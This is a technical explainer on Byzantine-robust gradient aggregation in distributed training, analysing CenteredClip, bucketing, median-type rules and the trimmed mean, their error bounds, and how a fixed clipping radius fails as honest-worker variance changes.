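# Bucketing and CenteredClip: Byzantine-robust aggregation when the variance of honest workers changes

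## The aggregation problem and a guarantee that scales with variance

Byzantine-robust aggregation is the problem of estimating an average from vectors sent by many machines when some of the machines may send anything. It arises in distributed training, where a group of computers, called workers, trains one machine-learning model together. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the workers. Each worker then computes a gradient, a vector with one entry per model parameter that points in the direction that increases the model's error on that worker's data fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction. In federated learning, which follows the same scheme, the data never leave the workers, so the server cannot check a gradient against the data used to compute it.

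The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease on the "Byzantine generals", a puzzle about reaching agreement when some parties are traitors. But a Byzantine worker need not be malicious. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists software and hardware bugs, poisoned data, and attackers who control part of the system among the causes.

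Two techniques from the early 2020s, CenteredClip and bucketing, are designed to keep the server's estimate accurate despite Byzantine workers. CenteredClip limits how far any one vector can move a running estimate of the average. Bucketing averages random groups of vectors, then passes the group averages to a standard aggregation rule. Researchers judge both by the same standard, which is that the error should be proportional to how much the honest workers' vectors differ. That difference changes during training.

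### What the attackers may do

Suppose n workers send vectors x₁, …, xₙ to a server. The workers in a set G are honest, meaning they follow the protocol, and the rest make up at most a fraction δ < 1/2 of the total. The server must estimate x̄, the average of the honest workers' vectors, without being given the membership of G.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) assumes that Byzantine workers have access to everything the honest workers compute, and *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) also allows them to collude. Apart from the limit on their number, the main restriction on the attackers is that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper that no algorithm could converge if attackers could take over a different set of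 machines in every round. As a simple safeguard against workers who change identity, they suggest registering all participants in advance.

Under these conditions, a single attacker can make a plain average useless by forcing it to any value z. The attacker adds up the other workers' vectors and sends nz minus that sum. For example, if nine honest workers each send the number 1 and the attacker wants an average of −100, the attacker sends −1,009. The ten numbers then total −1,000 and average −100. Since the server moves the model by a multiple of this average, the attacker controls the training. An attacker who could not see the other vectors could not set the average exactly, but could still push it arbitrarily far by sending a large enough vector.

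### Four standard rules, and a case that defeats three of them

The usual defence replaces the average with an aggregation rule, or aggregator, that is less influenced by outliers. Four such rules are common in the literature. Below, x̂ stands for the output, [x]ₖ for the k-th coordinate of a vector x, and "argmin" for the choice that makes an expression smallest.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate separately: [x̂]ₖ = median([x₁]ₖ, …, [xₙ]ₖ).
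- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs: x̂ = argminᵥ Σᵢ ‖v − xᵢ‖. In experiments it often goes by the name RFA, for "robust federated averaging".
- The trimmed mean drops the δn largest and the δn smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest: [x̂]ₖ = (1/(n − 2δn)) · Σ [xⱼ]ₖ, where the sum runs over the values that remain.
- Krum returns one of the inputs, the one that lies closest to its own neighbours: x̂ = argmin over xᵢ of Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 vectors xⱼ nearest to xᵢ and f is the number of Byzantine workers.

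All four withstand the attack above, returning 1 when nine inputs are 1 and one is −1,009. This was roughly the goal of classical robust statistics, in which a method's output should stay finite even when a large share of its inputs is corrupted (the largest share it can tolerate is its breakdown point). It mattered less whether that output was a good estimate of the average.

This matters a great deal in training, as a small example from Karimireddy and colleagues shows. Suppose an odd number of workers each hold +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers, and none is an attacker. With six workers at +1 and five at −1, the mean is 1/11, or about 0.09, but the median is +1. The geometric median is also +1, because in one dimension it is the same as the median. Krum can only return one of its inputs, and it picks a +1 because the +1 workers have more neighbours at distance zero. If one +1 worker switched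 to −1, all three rules would jump to −1, while the mean would move by less than 0.2. Adding more workers doesn't help either. With a million and one workers, the mean is almost exactly 0 and the three rules still return +1 or −1.

The trimmed mean avoids this problem. If it drops one value from each end of the eleven, five +1s and four −1s remain, and their mean is 1/9, close to the true mean, 1/11.

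The problem also arises in less extreme cases than two clusters of equal size. Karimireddy and colleagues consider a smooth distribution with a single peak and a long right tail, with density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. A server that takes the median of such values will be about 0.24 too low however many workers it has, because the median gives the tail less weight than the mean does. The paper uses examples like these to prove that, on some simple convex problems with noise of bounded variance, ordinary averaging reaches the optimum but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not, however many workers there are and even with no attacker present.

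They note that median-type rules may be good enough in practice for standard image recognition with large batches (many training examples per gradient), where the noise is close to Gaussian and the mean and median nearly coincide. Larger batches stop helping once the workers hold different kinds of data. Karimireddy and colleagues point out in the bucketing paper that if one worker has only images of one digit and the next has only images of another, averaging over more of each worker's own images brings the two gradients no closer together. No single worker is representative of the whole, so a rule designed to find a representative worker will produce a result that reflects only part of the data.

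### The definition of a robust aggregator

A better standard has to bound the distance between x̂ and x̄, and the bound needs a natural unit. The 2021 paper takes that unit from the honest workers themselves. Suppose that the honest vectors are random and independent, and that for any two honest workers i and j

E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ρ²,

where E denotes the expected value. The number ρ² is the honest spread. For ±1 values drawn by fair coin flips it equals 2, since two workers differ half of the time and their squared distance is then 4. An aggregator is robust, in the sense of Karimireddy and colleagues, if for every δ up to some limit δ_max its output satisfies

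E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ cδρ²

with a constant c. Two numbers thus describe a rule. The limit δ_max is its breakdown point, as in the classical theory, and c measures the quality of its answer below that point.

It makes sense for the error to grow with ρ². The most effective attacks known in 2021 hid small shifts inside the natural variation of honest gradients, and attackers can hide larger shifts when honest workers vary more.

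The bound is zero when δ = 0 or ρ = 0, so in either case the rule must return x̄ exactly. In the first case, there are no Byzantine workers. In the second, all honest vectors are identical and in the majority, so the rule can identify them. The three median-type rules return x̄ exactly when ρ = 0 but can fail to when δ = 0. In the ±1 example, where δ = 0, their squared error is close to 1, although the definition allows none.

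The δ in the bound is the share of attackers that the server allows for, since the server rarely knows the true share. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by defining δ as an estimate no smaller than the real fraction. A server that allows for 10 per cent of workers being attackers when there are none therefore gets the guarantee for δ = 0.1, which does not ensure exact recovery as the δ = 0 case does.

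### Why no rule can do better than order δρ²

When there are no attackers, averaging becomes more accurate as more workers join, since the squared error of a mean of n independent values falls like 1/n. No aggregation rule can achieve this if some workers are attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues show why with an argument adapted from robust statistics, in which they construct two situations where the server can receive the same list of numbers although the right answers differ.

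In the first situation, every worker is honest. Each independently holds the large value ρ/√δ with probability δ/2, and 0 otherwise. The expected squared distance between two workers' values is ρ²(1 − δ/2), just inside the permitted spread, and each value has mean (δ/2) · ρ/√δ = ρ√δ/2.

In the second situation every honest worker holds 0. The Byzantine workers send as many copies of ρ/√δ as would have turned up by chance in the first situation, and any remaining Byzantine workers send 0. The two lists are the same whenever that number of copies is at most δn, the number of Byzantine workers. This happens at least half of the time by Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches twice its mean at most half of the time), because on average δn/2 large values turn up by chance.

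With 100 workers, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, around five workers report the large value, which is about 3.2. If those five are honest and hold rare data, the right answer is about 0.16. If they are five of the ten permitted attackers and made the numbers up, the right answer is 0. The server receives the same hundred numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both.

The two correct answers are ρ√δ/2 apart. A rule that answered halfway between them would have a squared error of δρ²/16 in each case, so the proof doesn't establish the error of at least δρ² that Karimireddy and colleagues state in their theorem. It does establish a lower bound of order δρ². This bound doesn't depend on n, so adding workers cannot push the error below a fixed multiple of δρ². A rule that satisfies the definition is therefore optimal up to its constant c.

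δ must be below one half. If half of the workers send a and the other half send b, the server cannot tell which half is honest, even if it knows that ρ = 0. The attackers can make a and b as far apart as they like.

### Rules that may not use ρ²

The 2021 definition does not restrict the rule's inputs, so a designer who knows ρ² can use it in the rule. CenteredClip relies on this because its clipping radius, the maximum length of a vector's difference from the running estimate after clipping, must suit the spread of the honest workers' vectors.

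Karimireddy and colleagues tightened the definition in the 2022 version of the bucketing paper. The inequality stayed the same, but the rule may now take only δ as an input and must meet the bound for any value of ρ². They call such a rule an agnostic robust aggregator. They made the change because ρ² keeps changing during training, whereas the fraction of Byzantine workers stays constant. A server can set δ once before training, but it would have to estimate ρ² again in every round, using vectors that include some from attackers.

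A rule can satisfy the inequality in one round and miss it badly in another. Suppose the honest vectors draw closer together during training, so that ρ falls from 10 to 0.1. The permitted squared error then falls by a factor of 10,000, and an agnostic rule has to meet the tighter bound with no change of settings. Medians, trimmed means and Krum at least scale correctly. If every input shrinks by a factor of 100, so does their output, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to ρ². A rule with a fixed length parameter does not scale this way.

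### Averages over pairs, and bounds without probability

*Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) later adjusted the definition. It keeps the bound cδρ² and the distinction between ordinary and agnostic rules, but requires only that the average of E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over all pairs of honest workers stay below ρ². The paper calls the original condition, which every pair must meet, "marginally stronger", but the difference can be large when one honest worker is unusual. Suppose nine honest workers hold 0 and a tenth holds 10. The original condition requires ρ² to be at least 100. Only 9 of the 45 pairs include the tenth worker, so the average over pairs is 20, and for the same c and δ the permitted error is one fifth as large.

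Allouah and colleagues do without probability altogether. With f Byzantine workers among n, they require that for every possible list of inputs, and every subset S of n − f of them with average x̄_S,

‖x̂ − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where the sum runs over the members of S. The factor after κ is the ordinary variance of the vectors in S. It equals half of their average squared distance over all ordered pairs (each vector's pairing with itself included), so the two ways of measuring spread differ by little more than a factor of two. Allouah and colleagues prove that a rule whose κ is of order f/n is also an agnostic robust aggregator, and that no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f).

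The table below compares the four standard rules in this form. Its formulas are upper bounds on κ that Shi and colleagues collected from that work, with δ in place of f/n, and the last two columns give their values.

| Rule | Bound on κ | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6 + 6δ/(1 − 2δ) | 6.06 | 8.00 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + δ/(1 − 2δ))² | 4.08 | 7.11 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + δ/(1 − 2δ))² | 4.08 | 7.11 |
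| Trimmed mean | (6δ/(1 − 2δ)) · (1 + δ/(1 − 2δ)) | 0.06 | 2.67 |
| Lower limit for any rule | δ/(1 − 2δ) | 0.01 | 0.33 |

For Krum and the two medians, the bound hardly changes as the fraction of attackers falls to zero. Their error in the ±1 example is about the size of the variance even with no attackers, so a loose bound can't be the explanation. Only these three rules need repair. The trimmed mean's coefficient goes to zero with δ, and δ is the only parameter it uses, so by this later analysis it was already an agnostic robust aggregator, with c a little under 7 for δ up to 0.2.

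## How CenteredClip works and what radius its proof needs

The median-type rules fail the 2021 definition of a robust aggregator, so Karimireddy and colleagues needed to show that some rule satisfies it. Their candidate was CenteredClip. The server starts from a guess v at the honest average (the centre) and makes the update

v ← v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

where the sum runs over all n workers and τ is the clipping radius.

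The server subtracts the centre v from each worker's vector. If a difference is longer than τ, the server shortens it to length τ without changing its direction. With τ = 5, for example, the difference (30, 40), which has length 50, becomes (3, 4). The server then averages the n differences and adds the result to v to get the new centre. If no difference is longer than τ, the new centre is the plain average of the workers' vectors, whatever v was.

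The server chooses a radius, a starting centre and a number of repetitions. By default it starts from the previous round's output and updates once. That output is usually a reasonable guess at the honest average, which changes little because the model takes only a small step per round. In networks without a central server, each machine combines its neighbours' vectors. It usually starts from its own vector, according to *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026), and a single update is still recommended.

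CenteredClip cannot work without the centre v. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no robust aggregator can have the form (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ), where f uses no information besides xᵢ. If all n workers send the same vector x, a robust rule must return x, so f(x) = x for every x, and the rule is the plain average, which is not robust. CenteredClip also averages separately processed vectors, but the processing depends on v and τ.

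### A worked example

Suppose nine honest workers send 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 12, which average 10, and one Byzantine worker sends 1,000. The plain average is 109. With radius τ = 5 and a starting centre of 9, the honest workers' differences from the centre are −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. None exceeds the radius, and they add up to 9. The Byzantine difference is 991, which the server cuts to 5. The ten differences then average 14/10 = 1.4, so the centre moves to 10.4.

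| Updates made | Centre, starting from 9 | Centre, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 10.54 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 10.554 | 10.44 |
| 4 | 10.555 | 10.544 |

The attacker would gain nothing by sending 1,000,000, since every number more than 5 above the centre has the same effect. One input can shift the output by at most τ/n, which is 0.5 here.

When the centre starts at 0, all ten differences exceed 5, so the first update moves the centre by exactly 5. No update can move it further than τ. If the centre starts 100 away from the honest average, one update with τ = 5 leaves it at least 95 away, so the starting centre matters a lot when there is only one update.

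Both columns approach 10 + 5/9, or about 10.56, where the nine honest differences add up to −5 and cancel the Byzantine worker's +5. When the starting value is 9, the first update gives an estimate closer to 10 than the final value is, so extra updates can make the estimate slightly worse.

The point that the repeated updates converge to depends on τ. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes the rule as behaving like the mean for points within the radius and like the median for points outside it. The result tends to the geometric median as τ shrinks to zero and to the mean as τ grows. In the example, the centre settles at 10.33 for τ = 1, at 15.56 for τ = 50 and at the plain average of 109 for any τ of 891 or more. Statisticians call this compromise the Huber estimator, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964. It minimises the sum of a penalty on each point's distance from the centre,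 which grows with the square of the distance up to τ and linearly beyond it.

### Where the error comes from

Karimireddy and colleagues begin with an easy case, in which every honest vector has length at most ρ and the server clips around zero with radius ρ. Clipping then leaves the honest vectors unchanged, and the Byzantine workers, a share δ of the total, can move the average by an amount of order δρ. The squared error is therefore of order δ²ρ², which is better than the definition requires.

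But ρ² only bounds an expected squared distance, and a few honest vectors may lie much further from the rest. Suppose each honest worker holds 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1 and ρ² is 18, so ρ is about 4.2. A server that starts from the true mean and clips at radius ρ cuts the rare difference of 9 down to 4.2. The average clipped difference is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4.2 = −0.48, so with many workers the estimate drops from 1 to about 0.52, even with no attackers. This error doesn't depend on δ, while the permitted error cδρ² shrinks with δ. A radius of ρ is therefore too small when the server expects few attackers.

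The general proof covers one update. Here μ is the expected honest vector, and B² is a bound on the expected squared distance between the starting centre and μ. The error of the new centre has three parts, which the proof bounds separately.

Clipping bias is the error in the example above. An honest vector within τ of the centre adds nothing to it. For a vector at a distance d greater than τ, clipping removes a length of d − τ, which is less than d and therefore less than d²/τ. Averaging over the honest workers gives a bias of at most E‖xᵢ − v‖²/τ, which is of order (ρ² + B²)/τ. This bound is loose by at least a factor of four, because d − τ never exceeds d²/(4τ).

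The next part is sampling noise, which makes the average of a finite number of honest vectors differ from μ even without clipping. Clipping never moves two points further apart, so it cannot increase the variance of any honest vector. The average of |G| independent vectors then has a variance of at most ρ²/|G|, which is no more than 2δρ² because at least half of the workers are honest and at least one is Byzantine. (If the server allows for no Byzantine workers, the proof sets the radius to infinity and the rule returns the exact average.) The noise bound doesn't contain τ, but it requires the clipped vectors to be independent of each other, so the centre must not depend on the vectors that the server is about to clip.

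The remaining error comes from Byzantine vectors. After clipping, each one lies within τ of the centre, which is typically within B of μ. If Byzantine vectors make up a share δ of the inputs, they shift the average by at most about δ(τ + B), which is of order δτ when τ is larger than B.

### Choosing the radius

A larger radius reduces the bias and increases the pull. If the centre is about as good as a typical honest vector, so that B is of order ρ, the bias is of order ρ²/τ and the pull of order δτ. They are equal at

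τ = ρ/√δ.

Both are then of order √δ·ρ, and their squares are of order δρ², as the definition requires. By this rule of thumb, the radius is about 3ρ when a tenth of the workers may be Byzantine and 10ρ when one in a hundred may be. When the server allows for fewer attackers, each extra unit of radius does less harm, so the server can use a larger radius to leave more room for unusual honest vectors.

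This is also the size of the rare honest values in the lower-bound argument. Clipping at a radius of this order keeps much of their contribution, but it also keeps much of the contribution of Byzantine workers who send the same values.

The proof itself prints an exact formula:

τ² = 4(1 − δ)(4ρ² + (4/3)B²) / (√3·δ).

The factors 4 and 4/3 come from the inequality ‖a + b‖² ≤ 4‖a‖² + (4/3)‖b‖², which separates the spread of the honest vectors from the error of the centre. For δ = 0.1 and ρ = B = 1, the formula gives τ² ≈ 111 and a radius of about 10.5.

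The printed formula for τ² seems to contain an error. In the proof, the squared bias is at most (1 − δ)²(4ρ² + (4/3)B²)²/τ², and the part of the squared pull that depends on the radius is (4/3)δ²τ². Setting these equal gives 3/8 of the printed τ², which makes the radius about 6.4 instead of 10.5. The next lines of the proof match this smaller radius. The printed radius makes the combined bound on bias and pull about one and a half times as large as the smaller radius does, so the guarantee's exact constants change but its order stays the same.

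Either radius clips almost no honest vectors. With ρ = B = 1, the expected squared distance of an honest vector from an independent centre is at most 1.5, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it lies more than 6.4 from the centre is below 4 per cent.

In the worked example, these radii give larger errors than τ = 5. The nine honest values have an average squared distance of 5 over all pairs, and the starting centre of 9 is 1 away from the honest average, so ρ² = 5 and B² = 1. The printed formula then gives a radius of 21, and the balanced one gives 13. One update from 9 moves the centre to 12.0 with the printed radius and 11.2 with the balanced one, compared with 10.4 for τ = 5. Both errors are well within what the theory permits. Larger radii reduce the clipping of honest vectors far from the rest, but this example has no such vectors, so the larger radii increase the attacker's influence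 without improving the estimate.

Another way to remove the bias is to assume a hard limit G on gradient length. If the centre and every honest gradient have length at most G, every honest gradient is within 2G of the centre, so a clipping radius of 2G leaves them all unchanged, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. But Byzantine workers can still shift the result by an amount of order δG, even when the honest gradients nearly coincide.

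The balanced radius avoids this by depending on ρ and B, which the server must somehow know in every round.

### The 2021 theorem and its constants

With the balanced radius and an independent centre, the squared distance of the new centre from μ is on average at most about

8δB² + 22δρ².

If the centre starts within a squared distance of B² = ρ² from μ, this bound is 30δρ². The honest average x̄ is within a squared distance of 2δρ² from μ, so the squared error measured from x̄ is less than 50δρ². One update from a good centre is therefore enough for a robust aggregator, and Karimireddy and colleagues use this result to justify their default of a single iteration.

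Their main theorem covers an arbitrary starting point. After l updates, for δ ≤ 0.1,

E‖v_l − x̄‖² ≤ (9.7δ)^l · 3·E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000δρ².

The first term is what remains of the starting error. Each update multiplies this term by 9.7δ, which is 0.97 when δ = 0.1. If the starting centre has a squared error of 100ρ², the term takes about 260 updates to fall to δρ² when δ = 0.1, and 13 when δ = 0.05. The guaranteed rate is much slower than the rate in the worked example, where each update cuts the distance to the final value by a factor of ten once no honest difference exceeds the radius.

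The second term, 4000δρ², does not go away. At δ = 0.1 it equals 400ρ², which corresponds to an error of 20ρ. The coordinate-wise median, one of the rules CenteredClip was meant to improve on, has a worst-case bound of about 2.5ρ² at the same δ. The median's bound stays near 2ρ² as δ falls to zero, while 4000δρ² vanishes, so CenteredClip's bound is smaller only when fewer than one worker in 2,000 is Byzantine.

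Most of the 4,000 comes from how the proof handles repeated updates. After one update, the centre depends on the honest vectors, so the clipped vectors in the next update are no longer independent and their average may be as noisy as a single vector. The proof avoids this by splitting the workers at random. The server runs the repeated updates on two thirds of them, which yields a centre with a squared error of up to 154ρ² once the effect of the starting point is negligible. It then uses this centre for one last update on the remaining third, whose vectors are still independent of it.

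Splitting the workers into two groups increases the constant in the bound. All the Byzantine workers might fall into the same group, so the proof must allow for a Byzantine fraction of 1.5δ in the larger group and 3δ in the smaller one. Putting 3δ and 154ρ² into the one-update bound gives 24δ · 154ρ² + 66δρ², or 3,762δρ², and the change from μ to x̄ raises the constant to 4,000. The figure of 154 is an extreme case because it is the sum of a geometric series whose ratio is close to 1 at δ = 0.1, which is also why the proof limits δ. At δ = 0.05, the ratio is about one half, the squared error of the centre drops below 10ρ², and the same steps give a final constant of about 400.

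People run the single-stage rule, which does not split the workers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Karimireddy and colleagues call the two-stage version in the theorem a technicality and believe the single-stage rule has similar guarantees, but they leave the proof to future work. They also say they did not try to optimise the constants, and that a better limit on δ may require a more careful analysis or a new rule.

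Their answer that one update from a good centre is enough is stronger, since the constant is then below 50 and there is no split. But it still relies on independence. In their training method, each worker sends a running average of its own gradients (worker momentum). The vectors that arrive in one round therefore contain gradients that also influenced the previous round's output, which is the current centre.

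### Later and tighter analyses

A bound does not need independence if it holds for every possible list of vectors, as the κ bounds for the standard rules do. The κ bounds use V, the variance of the honest vectors around x̄, which is about half of ρ². In terms of V, the 2021 constant of 4,000 becomes 8,000. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) states a version without randomness that has this constant, with the same limit of 0.1 on δ and the same factor of 9.7δ per update.

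Shi and colleagues (2025) analyse a single update from a centre whose squared distance from x̄ is at most V. They bound the error by 18√2·δ·√|G|·V, where |G| is the number of honest workers. With δ = 0.1, the coefficient of V is about 7.6 for nine honest workers and about 76 for 900. Read literally, this would mean that CenteredClip gets worse as honest workers join.

The square root comes from how Shi and colleagues bound the clipping bias. They replace the squared length of an average with the average of the squared lengths, which introduces fourth powers of the distances. If a single honest vector is responsible for all of the variance, the sum of these fourth powers is larger by a factor of |G|. Summing the lengths before squaring avoids this extra factor.

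*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) contains a bound of this better kind. In gossip, machines train without a server by exchanging vectors with their neighbours, and each machine sums clipped differences. With equal weights, that sum equals the amount by which one CenteredClip update moves the centre. Let M be the sum of ‖xᵢ − v‖² over the honest workers, divided by n. The squared distance between the clipped sum over all workers and the unclipped sum over the honest workers is then at most 2δM. For an idealised "oracle" version, the bound is δM.

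The sharper inequality mentioned earlier reproduces the oracle constant. The bias is at most M/(4τ) and the pull is at most δτ. These bounds are equal when τ = ½√(M/δ), where they sum to √(δM), whose square is δM. If the centre satisfies the condition of Shi and colleagues, one update therefore has a squared error of at most 3δV from x̄, or 5δV with the practical version's constant. Neither bound depends on the number of workers or requires the vectors to be random or independent.

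The same inequality shows that the limit of 0.1 on δ belongs to the proof and not to the rule. Let e be the distance between the centre and x̄. With the best radius for that update, the distance afterwards is at most

√(δ(1 − δ)(V + e²)) + δe.

For any δ below one half, repeating the update with a newly chosen radius each time lowers this bound to a fixed value, e² = δV/(1 − 2δ). This equals the lower limit that Allouah and colleagues proved, so CenteredClip with an ideal radius is as good as any rule can be in the worst case. However, the ideal radius depends on both V and e, and the server doesn't normally know e.

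In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) give a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f) for a rule that a server can run, where f is the number of Byzantine workers. The rule is a Huber estimator that they identify with CenteredClip, with a threshold that adapts to the data. With δ = f/n, the coefficient is 2δ/(1 − 3δ), so the guarantee holds when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. The table compares this coefficient with the other bounds as multiples of V.

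| Bound on the squared error, as a multiple of V | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenteredClip, 2021 theorem | 80 | 800 | none | none |
| Huber estimator, adaptive threshold | 0.02 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 2.67 | 7.88 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

At δ = 0.1, the new bound is 2,800 times smaller than the 2021 theorem's. It is at most four times the lower limit for δ up to 0.25, and it is smaller than the trimmed mean's bound for δ up to about 0.31.

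If the radius were fixed, no finite coefficient on V could bound the error. If all nine honest workers in the worked example sent exactly 10, V would be zero, but with τ = 5 the Byzantine worker would still move the centre to 10.56.

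## Why honest variance changes and how a fixed radius then fails

A clipping radius that suits one round may be far too large or too small for another. Worker momentum alone can reduce the honest spread ρ² about tenfold within fifty rounds, and some other techniques drive it to zero. A smaller spread leaves attackers less noise to hide in, but a server with a fixed radius gains little from it.

### Momentum averages out the noise

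A worker usually computes its gradient on a random batch of its data, so the result differs from the gradient on all of its data. The variance of this difference is the gradient noise σ². With worker momentum, each worker sends a running average

m_t = αg_t + (1 − α)m_{t−1},

where g_t is the gradient from round t and α is the weight on it. The noise from different rounds is independent, so much of it cancels in the average.

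Karimireddy and colleagues bound the spread for workers whose data come from the same distribution. Let d_t be the difference between the averages of two honest workers in round t. Their new gradients have an expected squared distance of at most 2σ², so

E‖d_t‖² ≤ (1 − α)²·E‖d_{t−1}‖² + 2α²σ².

In the first round α is 1, which means that each worker sends a plain gradient and the spread is at most 2σ². To simplify the sum over later rounds, the proof replaces (1 − α)² with the larger number 1 − α. For t ≥ 2 this gives

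ρ_t² = 2σ²(α + (1 − α)^(t−1)).

The first term is the level at which the bound settles, and the second is what remains of the noisy first round. The table below uses α = 0.1 and σ² = 1. Its last two columns give the solution of the recursion for noise of variance exactly 1, and are not from the paper. The first of these columns uses plain gradients in round 1, and the second uses running averages that start from zero.

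| Round | Published bound | Exact, first round sends plain gradients | Exact, averages start from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The pseudocode in the 2021 paper starts the averages from zero, although its convergence proof does not. With the zero start, the spread rises about fivefold instead of falling. Both versions end at the same level, but a radius chosen in the first round would later be too small for the pseudocode's version and too large for the proof's.

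The 2021 experiments adjusted the radius for momentum, with parameter β = 1 − α, by multiplying it by 1 − β when workers sent running averages. The bucketing paper set the radius to 10/(1 − β). If β goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the earlier rule makes the radius ten times smaller and the later one makes it ten times larger, while the long-run value of ρ falls by a factor of about 3.2. The later rule may be meant for workers that send unscaled sums of gradients, which are 1/(1 − β) times as long, but ρ would then grow only about threefold. Both rules fix the radius for the whole run, so neither follows the changes in the table.

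### Estimators whose noise vanishes

If α is constant, momentum leaves some noise however long training lasts. Variance-reduced estimators can remove all of it. Fedin and Gorbunov (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*, study one for workers that can all draw on the same dataset. Each worker stores an earlier version of the model, w, and its gradient on the full dataset, ∇f(w). In each round the worker samples b training examples and sends

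g = (1/b) · Σ (∇f_j(x) − ∇f_j(w)) + ∇f(w),

where x is the current model and ∇f_j is the gradient on example j. The sum estimates how much the gradient has changed since w. When x is close to w there is little change to estimate, so there is also little noise.

Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and two training examples, whose gradients are x + 1 and 3x − 1. The average gradient is 2x, so the best model is x = 0. At x = 0.1, an ordinary worker that samples one example sends 1.1 or −0.7, which has a variance of 0.81. A worker that has stored w = 0.3 sends 0.4 or 0. The average is still 0.2, but the variance is only 0.04. As x and w approach 0, the second worker's variance goes to zero while the ordinary worker's variance rises to 1.

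Fedin and Gorbunov prove for convex losses that the average of E‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over all pairs of honest workers is at most

(16L/b)(f(x) − f*) + (8/b)σ_k².

Here L limits how quickly the gradients change with the model, and f* is the lowest achievable loss. σ_k² is the average squared difference between the examples' gradients at the stored models and at the best model, not the gradient noise, despite its name. Both terms go to zero as training converges.

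The spread need not fall steadily. In the first round every worker's stored model is the current model, so all honest workers send ∇f(x) and ρ is zero. The spread then grows as the model moves away from the stored versions, and shrinks when workers replace them, which each worker does with a small probability per round. For the estimator that Gorbunov and colleagues use, the spread is at most a constant times the squared length of the model's last step, plus terms for differences in the workers' data. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, extend that method and say they need an agnostic aggregator because the variance changes.

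### Workers with different data

Momentum, like a larger batch, only averages over each worker's own data, so it doesn't make workers agree if their data differ. The heterogeneity ζ² measures this disagreement as the variance of the honest workers' true gradients around their average. The squared distance between two honest workers' true gradients is then about 2ζ², and the spread settles near 2ζ² plus whatever noise remains.

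This floor limits the mismatch between a fixed radius and the spread. Suppose σ² = 1, α = 0.1 and ζ² = 0.5. The spread starts at 3 and settles at no more than about 1.2, a fall by a factor of 2.5. With identical data, the same bound falls from 2 to 0.2.

However, the floor can disappear in a model with enough parameters to fit every worker's data at once. When such an overparameterised model reaches a solution that suits everyone, each worker's gradient is zero, so the gradients agree. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this case by replacing the constant ζ² with a bound that shrinks during training:

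average over honest workers of ‖∇fⱼ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ B²‖∇f(x)‖².

Here ∇fⱼ is worker j's true gradient, ∇f is the average over honest workers, and B² is the ratio of the bound on their disagreement to the squared length of ∇f. This B² is unrelated to the one that bounded the error of the starting centre. If B² = 4 and the length of ∇f shrinks from 10 to 0.1, the bound falls from 400 to 0.04.

A server can't use this formula to set its radius, because ‖∇f‖ is the length of the vector it is trying to estimate. It could substitute the length of its own previous output, but attackers may have influenced that. Momentum is more predictable, since its bound gives a schedule that the server could calculate before training if it knew σ², but the schedule ignores heterogeneity.

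### When the spread falls

Suppose a tenth of the workers are Byzantine (δ = 0.1) and ρ = 10 when the server chooses its radius. The rule of thumb τ = ρ/√δ gives 31.6. Assume the centre already equals the honest average and no honest vector is more than 31.6 away from it. The honest differences then add up to zero, while each attacker can contribute a difference of length 31.6 in the same direction. Together the attackers move the estimate by δτ = 3.16, a squared error of 10. This equals δρ², so the radius works as intended.

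If ρ then drops to 1, the attackers can still send the same differences and cause the same error. The figures below are calculated for this example.

| ρ | δρ² | Squared error with τ = 31.6 | Error divided by δρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | unlimited |

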